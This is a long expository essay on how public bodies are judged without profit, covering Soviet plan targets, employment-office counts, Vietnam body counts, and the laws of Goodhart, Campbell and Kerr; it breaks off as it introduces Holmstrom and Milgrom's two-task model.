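# Measures of success for public bodies beyond profit and budgets, and their lessons for automated systems

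## Why public bodies need measures of success other than profit

Public bodies, such as schools, police forces, hospital services and benefits agencies, are organisations that governments set up, and mostly fund from taxes, to do work that a legislature wants done. A *success parameter* is whatever a public body's overseers officially judge it by. It may be a number (the share of pupils who pass an exam), a standard (no prisoner sleeps on the floor) or a judgement (an inspector's verdict). The choice matters because officials change what they do once they know how their superiors will judge them. Firms have the same problem with their own departments, but profit gives them a ready measure for the firm as a whole.

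### What profit does for a firm

A firm's profit is its revenue minus its costs. A bakery's revenue is the price of a loaf times the number of loaves it sells, and its costs are the prices of flour, ovens and labour times the amount of each that it uses. Both are measured in money, so the owner can subtract one from the other. Sales also show how much customers value the bread, because nobody has to buy it. A customer who pays three euros for a loaf values it at three euros or more, and one who finds it stale goes to another shop.

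A bakery that keeps losing money closes. James Q. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, pointed out that a competitive market defines success this way even for organisations whose managers never define it themselves. Profit also makes it easier for owners to oversee a firm's managers. Jean Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, observed that owners broadly agree on wanting profit and can tie a manager's pay to figures close to it, such as earnings or the share price.

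Profit is a misleading measure of success when customers have nowhere else to go, or when production harms people who aren't part of the sale, as a factory's smoke does. Governments tend to intervene in these cases, and when they want to help people who could not pay. The lack of a profit figure is therefore usually deliberate. As Tirole notes, a government often intervenes because it thinks the pursuit of profit would give the wrong result.

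### Why public bodies have no equivalent

Public bodies differ from businesses most plainly in that their services lack a price. Ludwig von Mises, an economist and a fierce defender of markets, made this point in a 1944 essay described in Mises Daily's *The Heartbeat of the State*. He argued that a police department cannot sell its services, so its achievements have no market price, however valuable they are.

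A public employment office interviews people who are out of work, collects vacancies from employers and tries to match the two. Typically neither side pays, and some jobseekers come only because they would otherwise lose their unemployment benefit, so a manager can infer very little from a full waiting room about how well the office is doing.

The office also has several goals, and they conflict. Employers want vacancies filled fast, jobseekers want work that lasts, and the finance ministry wants fewer people on benefit. The quickest way to fill a vacancy is to send the candidate who needs the least help. Tirole argues that having many goals would be no obstacle in itself if a government could write down a formula such as

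S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a measured result and each w is the weight that the government gives it. An agency could then maximise S much as a firm maximises profit. But some of the x's resist measurement (Tirole's example is the US State Department's task of promoting the country's long-range security), and nobody can fix the w's in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and what is reasonable depends on the technology available, on unemployment, even on atmospheric conditions. For the employment office, somebody would have to settle how many quick placements equal one lasting job for a disabled client, and the answer could change at the next election.

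Public bodies have conflicting goals because they answer to different groups. In *Managing the Public Service Institution*, a 1975 talk to librarians, the management writer Peter Drucker called any group with the power to block an institution one of its "publics". Taxpayers are one such public for a school, and the same people see the school differently as parents. Drucker also repeated an old saying that a slave with three masters is a free man. Divided oversight carries a similar risk, since a manager who fails one master can usually claim to have been serving another. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) describes the constraints that managers face. Agencies are not allowed to keep what they earn for their members' benefit or arrange staff and money as their managers prefer, and they must serve goals that others choose for them.

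Many agencies also lack anything to compare themselves with. Ford's results help General Motors' owners judge their managers, whereas a national tax authority can be compared only with foreign ones. The employment office can be compared with those in other towns, though their labour markets differ. Tirole insists that these are all differences of degree. Large firms also have quarrelling owners and staff whose work is hard to measure.

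### Why a budget is no substitute

Overseers tend to fall back on budgets to judge public bodies, because every public body has one and it is measured in money. But a budget shows only costs. A legislature that gives an employment office four million a year cannot tell from the budget what it got in return. If the office underspends, the accounts look the same whether it found a cheaper way to match people to jobs or stopped answering the telephone.

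Savings and revenue can rise because the service is getting worse. Tirole describes a postal service that cuts costs while holding delivery times constant, and so makes more mistakes, and a tax collector who brings in more money by making life unpleasant for taxpayers. An employment office could cut spending on benefits without finding anyone a job, by making claims so tiresome that people give up. In *The Public Economy in Crisis*, June Sekera (2016) treats revenue-raising as a "perversion of purpose" that sets in when governments copy markets. This fits an agency that collects fees or fines as a by-product of another job, but it is too sweeping for a tax authority, whose purpose is to raise revenue.

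In a passage reprinted in *The Daily Drucker*, Drucker concluded that public bodies need a measure that does for them what profitability does for business, and that they have to start by setting objectives.

### Four ways to judge an employment office

Measures of a public body's work usually distinguish *inputs*, which are what it uses, such as money and staff, from *outputs*, which are what it produces, such as interviews or lessons, and *outcomes*, which are what changes in the world as a result. Christina Boswell's *Performance measurement and the production of trust* (2018) quotes the UK Treasury's definitions of outputs as the "immediate results" and outcomes as the "ultimate results". Boswell finds the two hard to separate in practice, because the distinction depends on how one states the goal. For example, placing someone in a job is an outcome if the employment office exists to fill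 vacancies, but only an output if it exists to get people into steady work.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews held | How busy the staff are | Whether anyone found a job | The same day |
| Placements made | Vacancies filled through the office | Whether the match was any good | Within weeks |
| Jobs kept a year later | Whether the match lasted | Whether the client would have found such a job unaided | After a year, once staff have traced the clients |
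| Earnings compared with what clients would have earned anyway | The difference the office made to pay | Other people who lost the job to a client; benefits that do not show up in pay | After a year or more, and only with a comparison group |

Employment offices have mostly counted the early steps of their work. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Statistical Procedure of Public Employment Offices*, a survey of practice in several countries, lists the same four counts for France and the United States: openings, applications, referrals and placements. These counts are cheap and quick to collect, and each is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

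Rating staff by a count of the first step in their work can lead them to neglect the rest, a problem documented since at least the 1950s. The accounting professor James Martin, in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, summarises a 1956 article by V. F. Ridgway about public employment interviewers whose superiors rated them by the number of interviews. They hurried through the interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. Robert Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, uses a similar case from the sociologist Peter Blau's fieldwork to explain that if staff put all their effort into interviewing and never contact an employer, they achieve nothing of value, however hard they work.

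Counting placements instead helps only in part. A reader's blog summary of Austin's book, also titled *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2008), describes a US agency that wanted to know whether people were still in their jobs six months later. Employers had already filled their vacancies and saw no reason to answer questions, so management measured placements and the ratio of interviews to placements. Interviewers then sent unqualified people to jobs and destroyed the records of interviews that had not led to placements. This second-hand account of one agency cannot show how common such behaviour is, but it does show why a manager might settle for a proxy while knowing its faults.

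The US General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, used three measures of success in *Leadership at the Employment Service*: the placement rate, the share of placements expected to last more than 150 days, and the average placement wage divided by the average wage in the community. The second measure relies on a forecast made when the client took the job, so it doesn't show whether the client stayed that long. The third compares clients' wages with their neighbours' wages, but doesn't show what the clients would have earned without the office's help.

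Comparing an office's results with what would have happened without it can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 600 of one office's 1,000 clients end up in work, in a town where 500 of them would have found jobs unaided. In a poorer town, another office gets 300 of its 1,000 clients into work, where only 100 would have found jobs alone. The first office has twice as many clients in work, but it got only 100 more people into work than would have found jobs anyway, while the second got 200 more. Nobody can observe the 500 or the 100, so an evaluator has to estimate them from similar people who did not use the office, ideally because a lottery kept them out. This takes too long to guide next month's work, so managers go on using quick proxies. How well those proxies track the slower measure should be tested, as researchers later did with US job-training programmes.

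### Indicators, targets and the people behind them

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that gives information about performance, whether or not consequences are attached. A *target* is a level of an indicator that somebody tells a body to reach, usually by a date. The same number can be either. Austin makes a similar distinction between informational measurement, which helps managers understand or schedule the work, and motivational measurement, which is intended to change how people behave. He says the difference lies entirely in how the measurement is used. If the employment office counts interviews by the hour to decide when to open a third desk, the count is informational. If it publishes a league table of interviewers, the count is motivational, even without a target.

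Managers cannot easily promise that a measure collected for information will never be used to judge staff. Staff know that any existing count could later decide a promotion, and Austin thinks they will act as though it will unless trust is unusually high. He mocks the popular comparison of performance figures to cockpit instruments. He argues that it would hold only if the aircraft's flaps and fuel lines were worked by gremlins who also controlled the readings and feared that the pilot might replace them.

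Economists describe this as a relation between a *principal*, who sets a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out and knows more about how to do it. The minister is principal to the head of the employment service, who is principal to the local manager. According to a common explanation that Boswell reports, measurement has spread since the 1980s because governments moved work to contractors and semi-independent agencies, lost direct control over it, and turned to targets and indicators to steer it from a distance. She finds this plausible but incomplete, because politicians also use targets to win voters' trust. Tirole advises principals to attach only weak rewards to measured results when other important results go unmeasured, because strong rewards draw effort away from the unmeasured ones (the multitask problem).

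### Wilson's four kinds of agency

How much a principal can measure depends on the work. In *Bureaucracy*, Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs, by which he meant what front-line staff do all day, and whether managers can observe their outcomes.

In a *production* agency, managers can observe both the work staff do and its results. A tax authority is the usual example, since a supervisor can see the returns a clerk has processed and the money that came in. Counts, costs and error rates are suitable measures here, along with some check on how staff treat people.

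In a *procedural* agency, managers can see the work but not its effect. Wilson's examples include the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose managers can count inspectors' visits and citations but can't tell whether this year's visits prevented illnesses that take twenty years to develop. Overseers can sensibly check whether inspectors follow a sound procedure, and occasionally commission a study of whether the procedure works.

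*Craft* agencies, by contrast, have results that are easy to observe and work that is not. An army at war works out of its commanders' sight, but they can see whether it holds a town. Principals can therefore judge the result and leave the method to training and professional pride. In peacetime the same army is procedural, because drills are easy to watch but readiness for war is hard to observe.

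In *coping* agencies, managers can observe neither the work their staff do nor its results. A police sergeant does not see most of what patrol officers do, and crime rises and falls for many reasons besides policing. Wilson wrote that managers in such agencies attend to alarms, which are signs that something has gone wrong. The economics paper *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) identifies complaints as perhaps the most common alarm. Wilson observed, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Wilson on Bureaucracy* (2013), that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime has gone up, but easily lose them over a beaten prisoner or an unanswered call. Alarms are useful, but they reveal only failures that somebody is able and willing to report.

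Wilson argued in his 1993 paper that coping agencies could measure their performance better on a smaller scale. He called the search for city-wide measures of police performance "doomed to failure", since response times and arrest rates may have no relation to public order. He proposed that police instead pick a specific problem in one neighbourhood, such as a bar with frequent brawls, and compare conditions before and after they act. They could track calls from that address, pay a resident to count drug dealers and sleeping vagrants at set hours, or telephone a random sample of residents. Wilson answered the objection that crime just moves nearby by saying that the evidence usually shows much less than full displacement. A harder problem is that a street can become quieter because the weather changed or the bar got a new owner, so a before-and-after count needs a similar street for comparison,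 just as the employment office needs similar jobseekers.

In this scheme, an agency's type depends partly on the outcome its principals choose. If the employment office's principals define success as placements, the office is close to a production agency. If they define it as earnings above what clients would have had anyway, managers can see the interviews but not the effect, and the office becomes procedural.

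### Moore's public value

Wilson's scheme is about what managers can observe, while Mark Moore of Harvard's Kennedy School asked what they should try to produce. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in *Understanding Public Value* (2017), credits him with coining the term "public value" in his 1995 book *Creating Public Value*. In this view, public managers create value for citizens, as business managers do for shareholders, and should actively look for ways to create more.

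Moore's main tool is the "strategic triangle", whose corners are public value, legitimacy and support, and operational capacity (Harvard, 2024, teaching slides). ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, presents them as tests. If the employment office wanted to send counsellors into prisons to line up jobs before inmates leave, the manager would ask whether this would achieve something worthwhile, whether the people with power over the office would support it and keep supporting it, and whether the office has the staff to do it. The people with that power, whom Moore calls the authorising environment, include lawmakers, interest groups, clients, regulators and the public. In *Creating Public Value*, Moore says the triangle mainly helps executives to spot opportunities and try out plans in their heads, though they can convert it into a way of monitoring progress. The triangle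 supplies no number, but in his 2013 sequel, *Recognizing Public Value*, Moore asked how one might account for public value.

The main objection is that the theory doesn't settle who decides what is valuable. Critics such as R. A. W. Rhodes and John Wanna have asked what entitles an unelected manager to form a view on this, since elections exist to decide it. In 2009, Alford and O'Flynn answered that the more hostile reactions rest partly on a misreading of Moore. They have a point, since under the triangle the manager does need support from elected politicians, among others. But the triangle works best when the people whose support is needed roughly agree. If the minister wants claimants off benefit by spring and the claimants want time to find decent work, the manager still needs the weights in Tirole's formula, and the triangle contains no rule for setting them.

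## City statistics, Soviet plan targets and programme budgeting, 1930s to 1960s

Herbert Simon ran into the problem of weights in 1935, when he was a nineteen-year-old politics student interviewing officials in Milwaukee for a term paper. The officials could not agree whether to spend spare parks money on play supervisors or on upkeep. According to *Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein, 2008), school board members thought of parks mainly as places for recreation, while public works officials thought of them as green space in a crowded city, so they could have disagreed about the spending even if they had agreed on every figure.

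### Ridley and Simon on city services

A year later Clarence Ridley, who directed the International City Managers' Association, hired Simon as his research assistant, and the two set out to survey ways of judging city services. Their reason, quoted in Horvath's *Ideals of Order* (2018), was that a generation earlier people had thought well of a city government if it was honest, but now they wanted it to be efficient too. Audits and legal checks helped catch a thieving treasurer, but gave a fire chief little guidance on how to run the department.

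In *Measuring municipal activities*, Ridley and Simon (1938) separated four things that city reports tended to confuse. For a fire service, *cost* is the money spent, and *effort* is the labour and equipment it buys, such as firefighters' hours. *Performance* is the work completed, such as buildings inspected and fires attended. *Results* are how far the service achieves its purpose, which they took to be keeping both fire losses and the cost of fire protection low. Later writers call cost and effort "inputs", performance "output" and results "outcomes". Separating them helps a mayor see that doubling the number of inspections is worth the money only if fewer buildings burn.

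Results were the hardest of the four to use. A city of wooden houses will lose more to fire than a city of brick ones, however good its firefighters are, and Ridley and Simon saw no way to separate the effect of the staff from that of local conditions when comparing cities. Some purposes, such as developing good citizens, were too vague to measure until somebody defined them concretely. Other measures contained hidden value judgements. Anyone using a death rate to judge a health department has to decide whether an old person's life counts the same as a child's, and anyone counting library loans has to decide whether the quality of the books matters. Ridley and Simon thought a rise in school reading scores meant little unless one knew what pupils went on to do with their reading. Even with perfect measures of each goal, somebody would have to decide how much each goal counted before judging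 the service as a whole.

Ridley and Simon called their standards "practical tools" for choosing between courses of action, in a 1937 passage that the city managers' association (now ICMA) later reprinted. Figures can help a fire chief choose between a new engine and two more inspectors, even if no total score can show whether the city is well run. Rothstein goes too far in reading the book as concluding that quantitative measures were mostly inappropriate for public services. Few people took Ridley and Simon's work further in the following decades. Tuttle, a former city manager, suggests that it was too practical for academics and too academic for practitioners.

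### How Soviet targets shaped goods

The Soviet Union went much further than any American city. From 1928 its planners set output targets for factories throughout the economy, and managers' pay and careers depended on meeting them. The factories sold what they made, but they had much the same problem as a public body because officials fixed the prices, so sales revealed little about what buyers wanted. Nove (1992), in *An Economic History of the USSR*, explains that this left the plan as the only working test of success. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, managers who met the output target received a bonus of 40 to 60 per cent of their monthly salary.

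No plan could list everything factories had to make. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) puts the number of identifiable goods at 12 million, while the annual plan matched supplies to needs for fewer than 30,000. Planners therefore grouped goods together and set a target for each group in a unit such as tonnes, metres or roubles of gross output, and managers chose whichever goods met the target most easily. Steelworks with targets in tonnes made sheet too heavy, because filling orders for thin sheet risked missing the target. Glassworks with targets in square metres made windows too thin. Furniture makers with targets in roubles built oversized sofas, and transport managers with targets in tonne-kilometres sent lorries on useless journeys. These are cases of *output distortion*, meeting a target by neglecting what is not measured.

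Nove calls such examples "semi-anecdotal". The most famous, a factory that met its quota by weight with one giant nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The stories show what the targets encouraged managers to do, but not what share of Soviet goods was unusable. The leadership knew of the problem, since Nikita Khrushchev complained about the sofas and about chandeliers that were too heavy because their makers had targets in tonnes.

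Planners tried to correct the distortions by adding indicators. Besides meeting the output total, factories had to make the right assortment of goods, cut costs and keep within a wage limit. Nove found that each addition brought its own distortion. A target for cutting costs, for example, discouraged managers from making a better product. The more indicators a factory had, the more likely they were to conflict. Using fewer also caused problems, because factories tended to stop making goods that the plan left out, such as frying pans.

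### Why supervisors went along with it

Joseph Berliner, an American economist, based his 1957 book *Factory and Manager in the USSR* largely on interviews with émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry. They described managers who hid spare capacity, hoarded materials, let quality slip and sometimes reported goods that did not exist. Officials who were supposed to stop this often ignored it. A ministry's plan was the sum of its factories' plans, and a local party secretary was responsible for the output of the whole district, so an official who exposed a factory's false figures would have damaged his own record.

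In one extreme case, according to the Hoover Institution, local authorities in Penza province in the late 1950s fell far behind in building a factory, told Moscow that it was finished, and then reported its output for more than a year. But some of the rule-breaking that Berliner described helped production. Managers traded favours to get materials that the official system failed to deliver, and Nove credits such informal links with keeping industry fairly steady during Khrushchev's reorganisations.

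### The ratchet effect and the threshold effect

Planners usually based next year's target on this year's output, which gave managers a reason to hide what their factories could do. Holding back performance to avoid a higher target later is known as the *ratchet effect*. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), an article on English hospital targets, quotes a 1958 paper in which Nove observed that a wise director fulfils 105 per cent of the plan "but never 125 per cent".

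Suppose a factory manager has a target of 100 units and can make 125. Meeting the target earns a bonus of 400 roubles, each unit above it earns another 10, and missing it earns nothing. Next year's target will equal this year's output. The manager expects to move to another job after the second year, so will produce as much as possible in that year. The factory can make 125 again if supplies arrive on time, but only 115 if they arrive late.

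| Output in year one | Bonus in year one | Target in year two | Bonus in year two, supplies on time | Bonus in year two, supplies late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 650 | 125 | 400 | 0 |
| 105 | 450 | 105 | 600 | 500 |

If supplies arrive on time, the manager earns 1,050 roubles over the two years whether the first year's output is 105 or 125 units. If they arrive late, the manager earns 950 roubles by producing 105 in the first year, but only 650 by producing 125. Producing 125 therefore risks 300 roubles for no gain, while producing 105 means the state loses 20 units in the first year. The result depends on the details of the scheme, and a manager who was sure of the supplies and wanted the money early would produce all 125. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton used a formal model of the standard Soviet bonus and reached a similar conclusion, that the ratchet typically, but not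 always, keeps output below capacity.

Planners could remove the manager's fear by fixing the target at 100 for every factory, whatever it made last year. But most of the bonus comes with the hundredth unit, so a manager has little reason to go on if the extra units are troublesome to make. Output therefore clusters just above the target, which is called the *threshold effect*. A common target puts pressure on weak factories but lets strong ones slacken. Planners can put pressure on the strong ones by basing each factory's target on its own record, but then managers have a reason to hide capacity again. For this reason, Bevan and Hood argue that attempts to limit either effect tend to make the other worse. Paying much more for each extra unit would weaken both effects, but it would also give the steelworks a stronger reason to make heavy sheet.

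### What the Soviet system achieved

Soviet planning achieved much of what Stalin wanted. Steel output rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940, and Soviet factories built more tanks than Germany's during the war. Nove compares the system under Stalin to a Western war economy, with a few overriding priorities, heavy industry first among them. Crude targets do least harm in such conditions, because a country very short of steel can use almost any steel. Farming and housing absorbed the shortfalls, and millions of people died in the famine that followed the seizure of peasants' land and grain.

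The targets cannot explain all of this growth, since the state was also moving huge numbers of villagers into factories and investing heavily. The Hoover Institution makes a similar point about Khrushchev's years, when production grew because industry used more labour, capital and raw materials rather than using them better. Official growth figures are also suspect, because they came from the same reports used to set managers' bonuses.

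Planning became harder after Stalin's death, as housing and consumer goods were made priorities too and shoppers began to refuse poor goods. By 1963 and 1964 even the official growth rate for industry had fallen below 8 per cent, according to Nove the lowest in peacetime apart from 1933. He also blames Khrushchev's constant reorganisations and a sharp rise in military spending, so the slowdown does not show how far the targets were at fault.

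### Blau's employment office

In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Peter Blau described milder forms of the same behaviour in an American public employment office. Austin drew on Blau's fieldwork for the case of staff judged by interviews alone. When a new manager at the office replaced the count of interviews with a fuller set of figures, including referrals, placements and the ratios between them, placements became the number that mattered most.

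Interviewers now had a reason to find people work, but also to keep vacancies from one another. They were supposed to share the openings that employers phoned in, but some hid the slips so they could fill the jobs themselves. A hidden vacancy might then stay open even when another interviewer had a suitable client.

Blau compared two small sections of the office. In one, the supervisor relied heavily on the figures when rating staff, and the interviewers competed. Those who hoarded the most vacancies tended to make the most placements. In the other, the supervisor gave the figures less weight, and the interviewers shared vacancies with each other. This cooperative section filled a larger share of its vacancies. A manager who looked only at individual scores would therefore have rewarded hoarding, even though it made the office less effective. But the cooperative interviewers also had a stronger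 shared idea of professional service, and their jobs had been more secure when they formed their working habits, so Blau's comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the way the supervisors used the figures.

### Ridgway on single, multiple and composite measures

In a 1956 article, "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements", V. F. Ridgway drew together cases like these and asked whether choosing better measures would solve the problem. One of his examples of a single measure was a law enforcement agency's quota of eight cases a month for each investigator. According to Martin's summary, investigators who were short of the quota near the end of the month picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

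One remedy is to measure several things, as Drucker had recommended for businesses two years earlier. Ridgway objected that staff then have to judge for themselves whether a gain on one measure is worth a loss on another. They can also excuse a poor result on one by pointing to a good result on another. A composite measure addresses this by combining the measures into a weighted total, as in Tirole's formula. The US Air Force used one to rate its crews, and Ridgway reported that it led to tension, low morale and hostility between crews.

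Ridgway doubted, as Austin later did, that figures collected purely for information leave behaviour unchanged, but his reason was that staff are likely to read them as defining the important parts of the job. He still thought measures useful. His cases show that each kind of measure can do harm, but not how often or whether the harm outweighs the benefit, and he ended by asking for more research.

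### Programme budgeting and the body count

The US government tried to use figures to choose between policies through its Planning, Programming and Budgeting System. Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford, introduced it when he became defence secretary in 1961, with the help of Charles Hitch and other economists from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. The existing defence budget listed spending by service and by type, such as pay or construction, so it showed what the Navy spent on wages but not what the country spent on deterring a nuclear attack.

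Hitch's staff grouped spending by purpose, putting the Air Force's bombers and missiles together with the Navy's missile submarines. They projected the cost of each several years ahead and compared what each would add. McNamara expected this to move money to where it did the most good, regardless of which service received it. The method suited nuclear weapons fairly well, because analysts could estimate what each type would cost and how many would survive an attack.

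No such comparison was possible in Vietnam. The war had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so commanders lacked the visible result that, in Wilson's scheme, makes an army at war a craft agency. They counted enemy dead instead. General William Westmoreland hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. The body count was not part of programme budgeting, and McNamara's own systems analysts doubted the strategy behind it because the enemy started most of the fighting and could reduce its losses by fighting less.

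Officers knew that a high body count helped their careers. Some units guessed at the number of dead, counted bodies twice or reported civilians as enemy soldiers. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the Army's 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. The Army's inspector general later wrote that there may have been between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and most who replied said that units had often inflated the count. The pressure to report high counts also gave soldiers a reason to shoot people they had not identified as enemies.

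In August 1965, President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian departments to adopt programme budgeting. Each had to sort its work into programmes, write memoranda comparing alternatives, and forecast costs over several years. Most departments had few trained analysts, and their goals were harder to compare than missiles were. Congress kept voting money under the old headings, so departments had to prepare their budgets in both forms. Officials mostly used the old form to make decisions.

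The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1969 that nobody knew how to do programme budgeting, because it required officials to compare too many aims at once. In June 1971 President Nixon's budget office told civilian departments that they no longer had to submit the programme documents, though the Defense Department kept its own version of the system. Allen Schick, in a 1973 account of the system's end, put more blame on its separation from routine budgeting. If Schick was right, a system tied more closely to routine budgeting might have survived, whereas Wildavsky's objection would apply to any version.

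## Goodhart, Campbell and the economics of unmeasured tasks, 1975 to 2002

For almost twenty years after Ridgway's 1956 article, the evidence on how measures go wrong consisted of individual cases. In 1975 and 1976 an economist, a management scholar and a psychologist each proposed a general statement of the problem. People now tend to call all three statements Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, though their predictions and evidence differ. None of the three scholars showed how strongly a principal should reward a measured task when other important tasks go unmeasured, a problem that Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom set out mathematically in 1991.

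### Goodhart and the British money supply

Goodhart worked at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks were starting to fight inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. A central bank cannot set inflation directly, so it looks for something it can influence that moves with inflation. The Bank's economists followed two measures of money. M1 was mainly cash and current accounts, and M3 also included deposits that earned interest. In data from the 1960s, both had a fairly steady relationship with incomes, prices and interest rates.

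In 1971 the Bank dropped its ceilings on bank loans, and the big banks gave up their agreement to offer the same interest rates. They began to compete for large deposits, and at times a company could borrow from one bank and earn more by depositing the money at another. This raised M3 without anybody producing or buying anything more. The Bank could still limit lending by ordering banks to lodge "special deposits" with it, but this made matters worse because banks that were short of funds then bid even higher for deposits.

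Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested how well the old relationships still held. He fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, its typical error over the earlier period. For M1, only two errors were that large. The equations explained M3 better once Hacche added the interest rate that banks were now paying on large deposits.

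In July 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In a first-person account reposted on a banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He had noticed that in most countries the breakdown was worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its target.

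The British evidence for this is weaker than the remark's fame suggests. According to Hotson's *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010), the government began publishing monetary targets only in 1976, the year after Goodhart spoke. M3 was already the Bank's preferred measure, but it included interest-bearing deposits, so the new banking rules would have disturbed it whether or not anyone was trying to control it. Goodhart had warned colleagues about this before the rules changed and advised them to watch M1. The government still chose M3 for the target it announced in July 1976, when it badly needed to restore confidence in sterling.

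Goodhart sees his law as close to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. He thinks his law is somewhat broader because it also covers the behaviour of the authorities. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they met it and may overlook manipulation to do so. Soviet ministries had similarly overlooked false figures from their factories.

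### Strathern's wording

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The Cambridge anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the spread of audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin on the history of accountability.

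Strathern's example, in a passage quoted in Wikiwand's *Goodhart's law*, is the upper second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it helps anybody tell students apart. This is a different problem from Goodhart's. If students work harder to get an upper second and all learn more, the target has worked and the universities may be teaching better than before, even though employers have lost a useful signal.

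Her wording also leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and his reference to control, and later versions depart further from his. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. But the Bank had M3 figures going back years, so counting M3 was not what made it go wrong. Researchers have since distinguished four mechanisms that share the name Goodhart's law.

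### Campbell on test scores and crime figures

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated his version in a 1976 paper. He proposed two "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". For example, a police force might corrupt the indicator by leaving burglaries out of its records, or distort its policing by giving up on burglaries to concentrate on easier crimes.

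Campbell's clearest case came from Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border. Private contractors brought teaching machines into schools to help children who had fallen behind, and were to be paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that they had delivered the agreed goal, a higher score on that test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of what pupils had learned when teachers were aiming at general competence. Once the scores became the goal, they stopped being good indicators and also distorted the teaching.

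Campbell's evidence on the police came largely from Jerome Skolnick's 1966 study of forces where superiors judged officers by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by recording a complaint only after they had solved the case, which was hard to detect because nobody else kept a record. They could also bargain with a burglar caught in the act. The more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, the lighter his sentence, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The clearance rate therefore rose while some of the real burglars went free. Campbell also cited studies of President Nixon's campaign against crime, which found that its main effect was to change the crime figures, as police forces left crimes out or recorded them as less serious.

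Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal. He compared Chicago's votes with its census returns to show that using statistics for political decisions corrupted them. People trusted the census more, even though officials took elaborate precautions to protect the vote and very few to protect the census. Campbell thought this trust was justified because votes decided who got jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

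The cost-of-living index is a partial exception to this pattern. Campbell said it was already used regularly in political decisions, yet seemed fairly resistant to distortion. This is probably because the statisticians who collect prices are not judged by whether prices rise, which suggests that the damage depends on who controls the data as well as on how much people use it. Campbell wanted researchers to study such indicators and to build in watchdogs like the Texarkana evaluator or the teachers' union that played a similar part in Seattle. He also urged evaluators to judge programmes but refuse to judge the individuals who ran them, partly because frightened administrators would sabotage the research.

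### Kerr on what organisations reward

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975 and updated it in 1995. The updated version opens by observing that people, like rats and monkeys, find out which activities bring rewards and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Kerr argued that many organisations reward behaviour they want to discourage. One of his examples was the orphanage, which exists to place children in good homes, but whose budget, staff numbers and director's standing often depend on how many children live there. A director who cares about these things has a reason to make adoption difficult.

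The number of children in an orphanage is easy to count accurately, so Kerr's problem can exist even when the figures are correct. He thought the problem arose partly because managers are drawn to objective criteria and to behaviour they can easily see. He also allowed for hypocrisy, because some organisations want what they reward and only claim to want the rest.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, objected that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that looks foolish may be part of a sensible balance. A police department, for example, needs officers to do a lot of what amounts to social work. The objection fits public bodies quite well, since they usually have conflicting goals. It is less convincing for the orphanage, where nobody would defend keeping children longer than necessary.

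These claims raise different concerns about a ministry that starts to reward employment offices for placements. Goodhart would expect placements to become a worse guide to whatever they used to predict, such as clients' later earnings. Campbell would expect false records and neglected clients, and more of both as the rewards grew. Kerr would ask why the ministry was rewarding placements if it wanted people to have lasting jobs. Even if all three were right, the reward could still be worth having, because an office might put more people into work even as its figures became less reliable. To decide how large the reward should be, the ministry needs a way to weigh gains in what it measures against losses in what it does not.

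### A model of two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when economic theory recommended paying for results. In one of their examples, a teacher is meant to teach both basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school authority is the principal and the teacher is the agent. The model has five parts.

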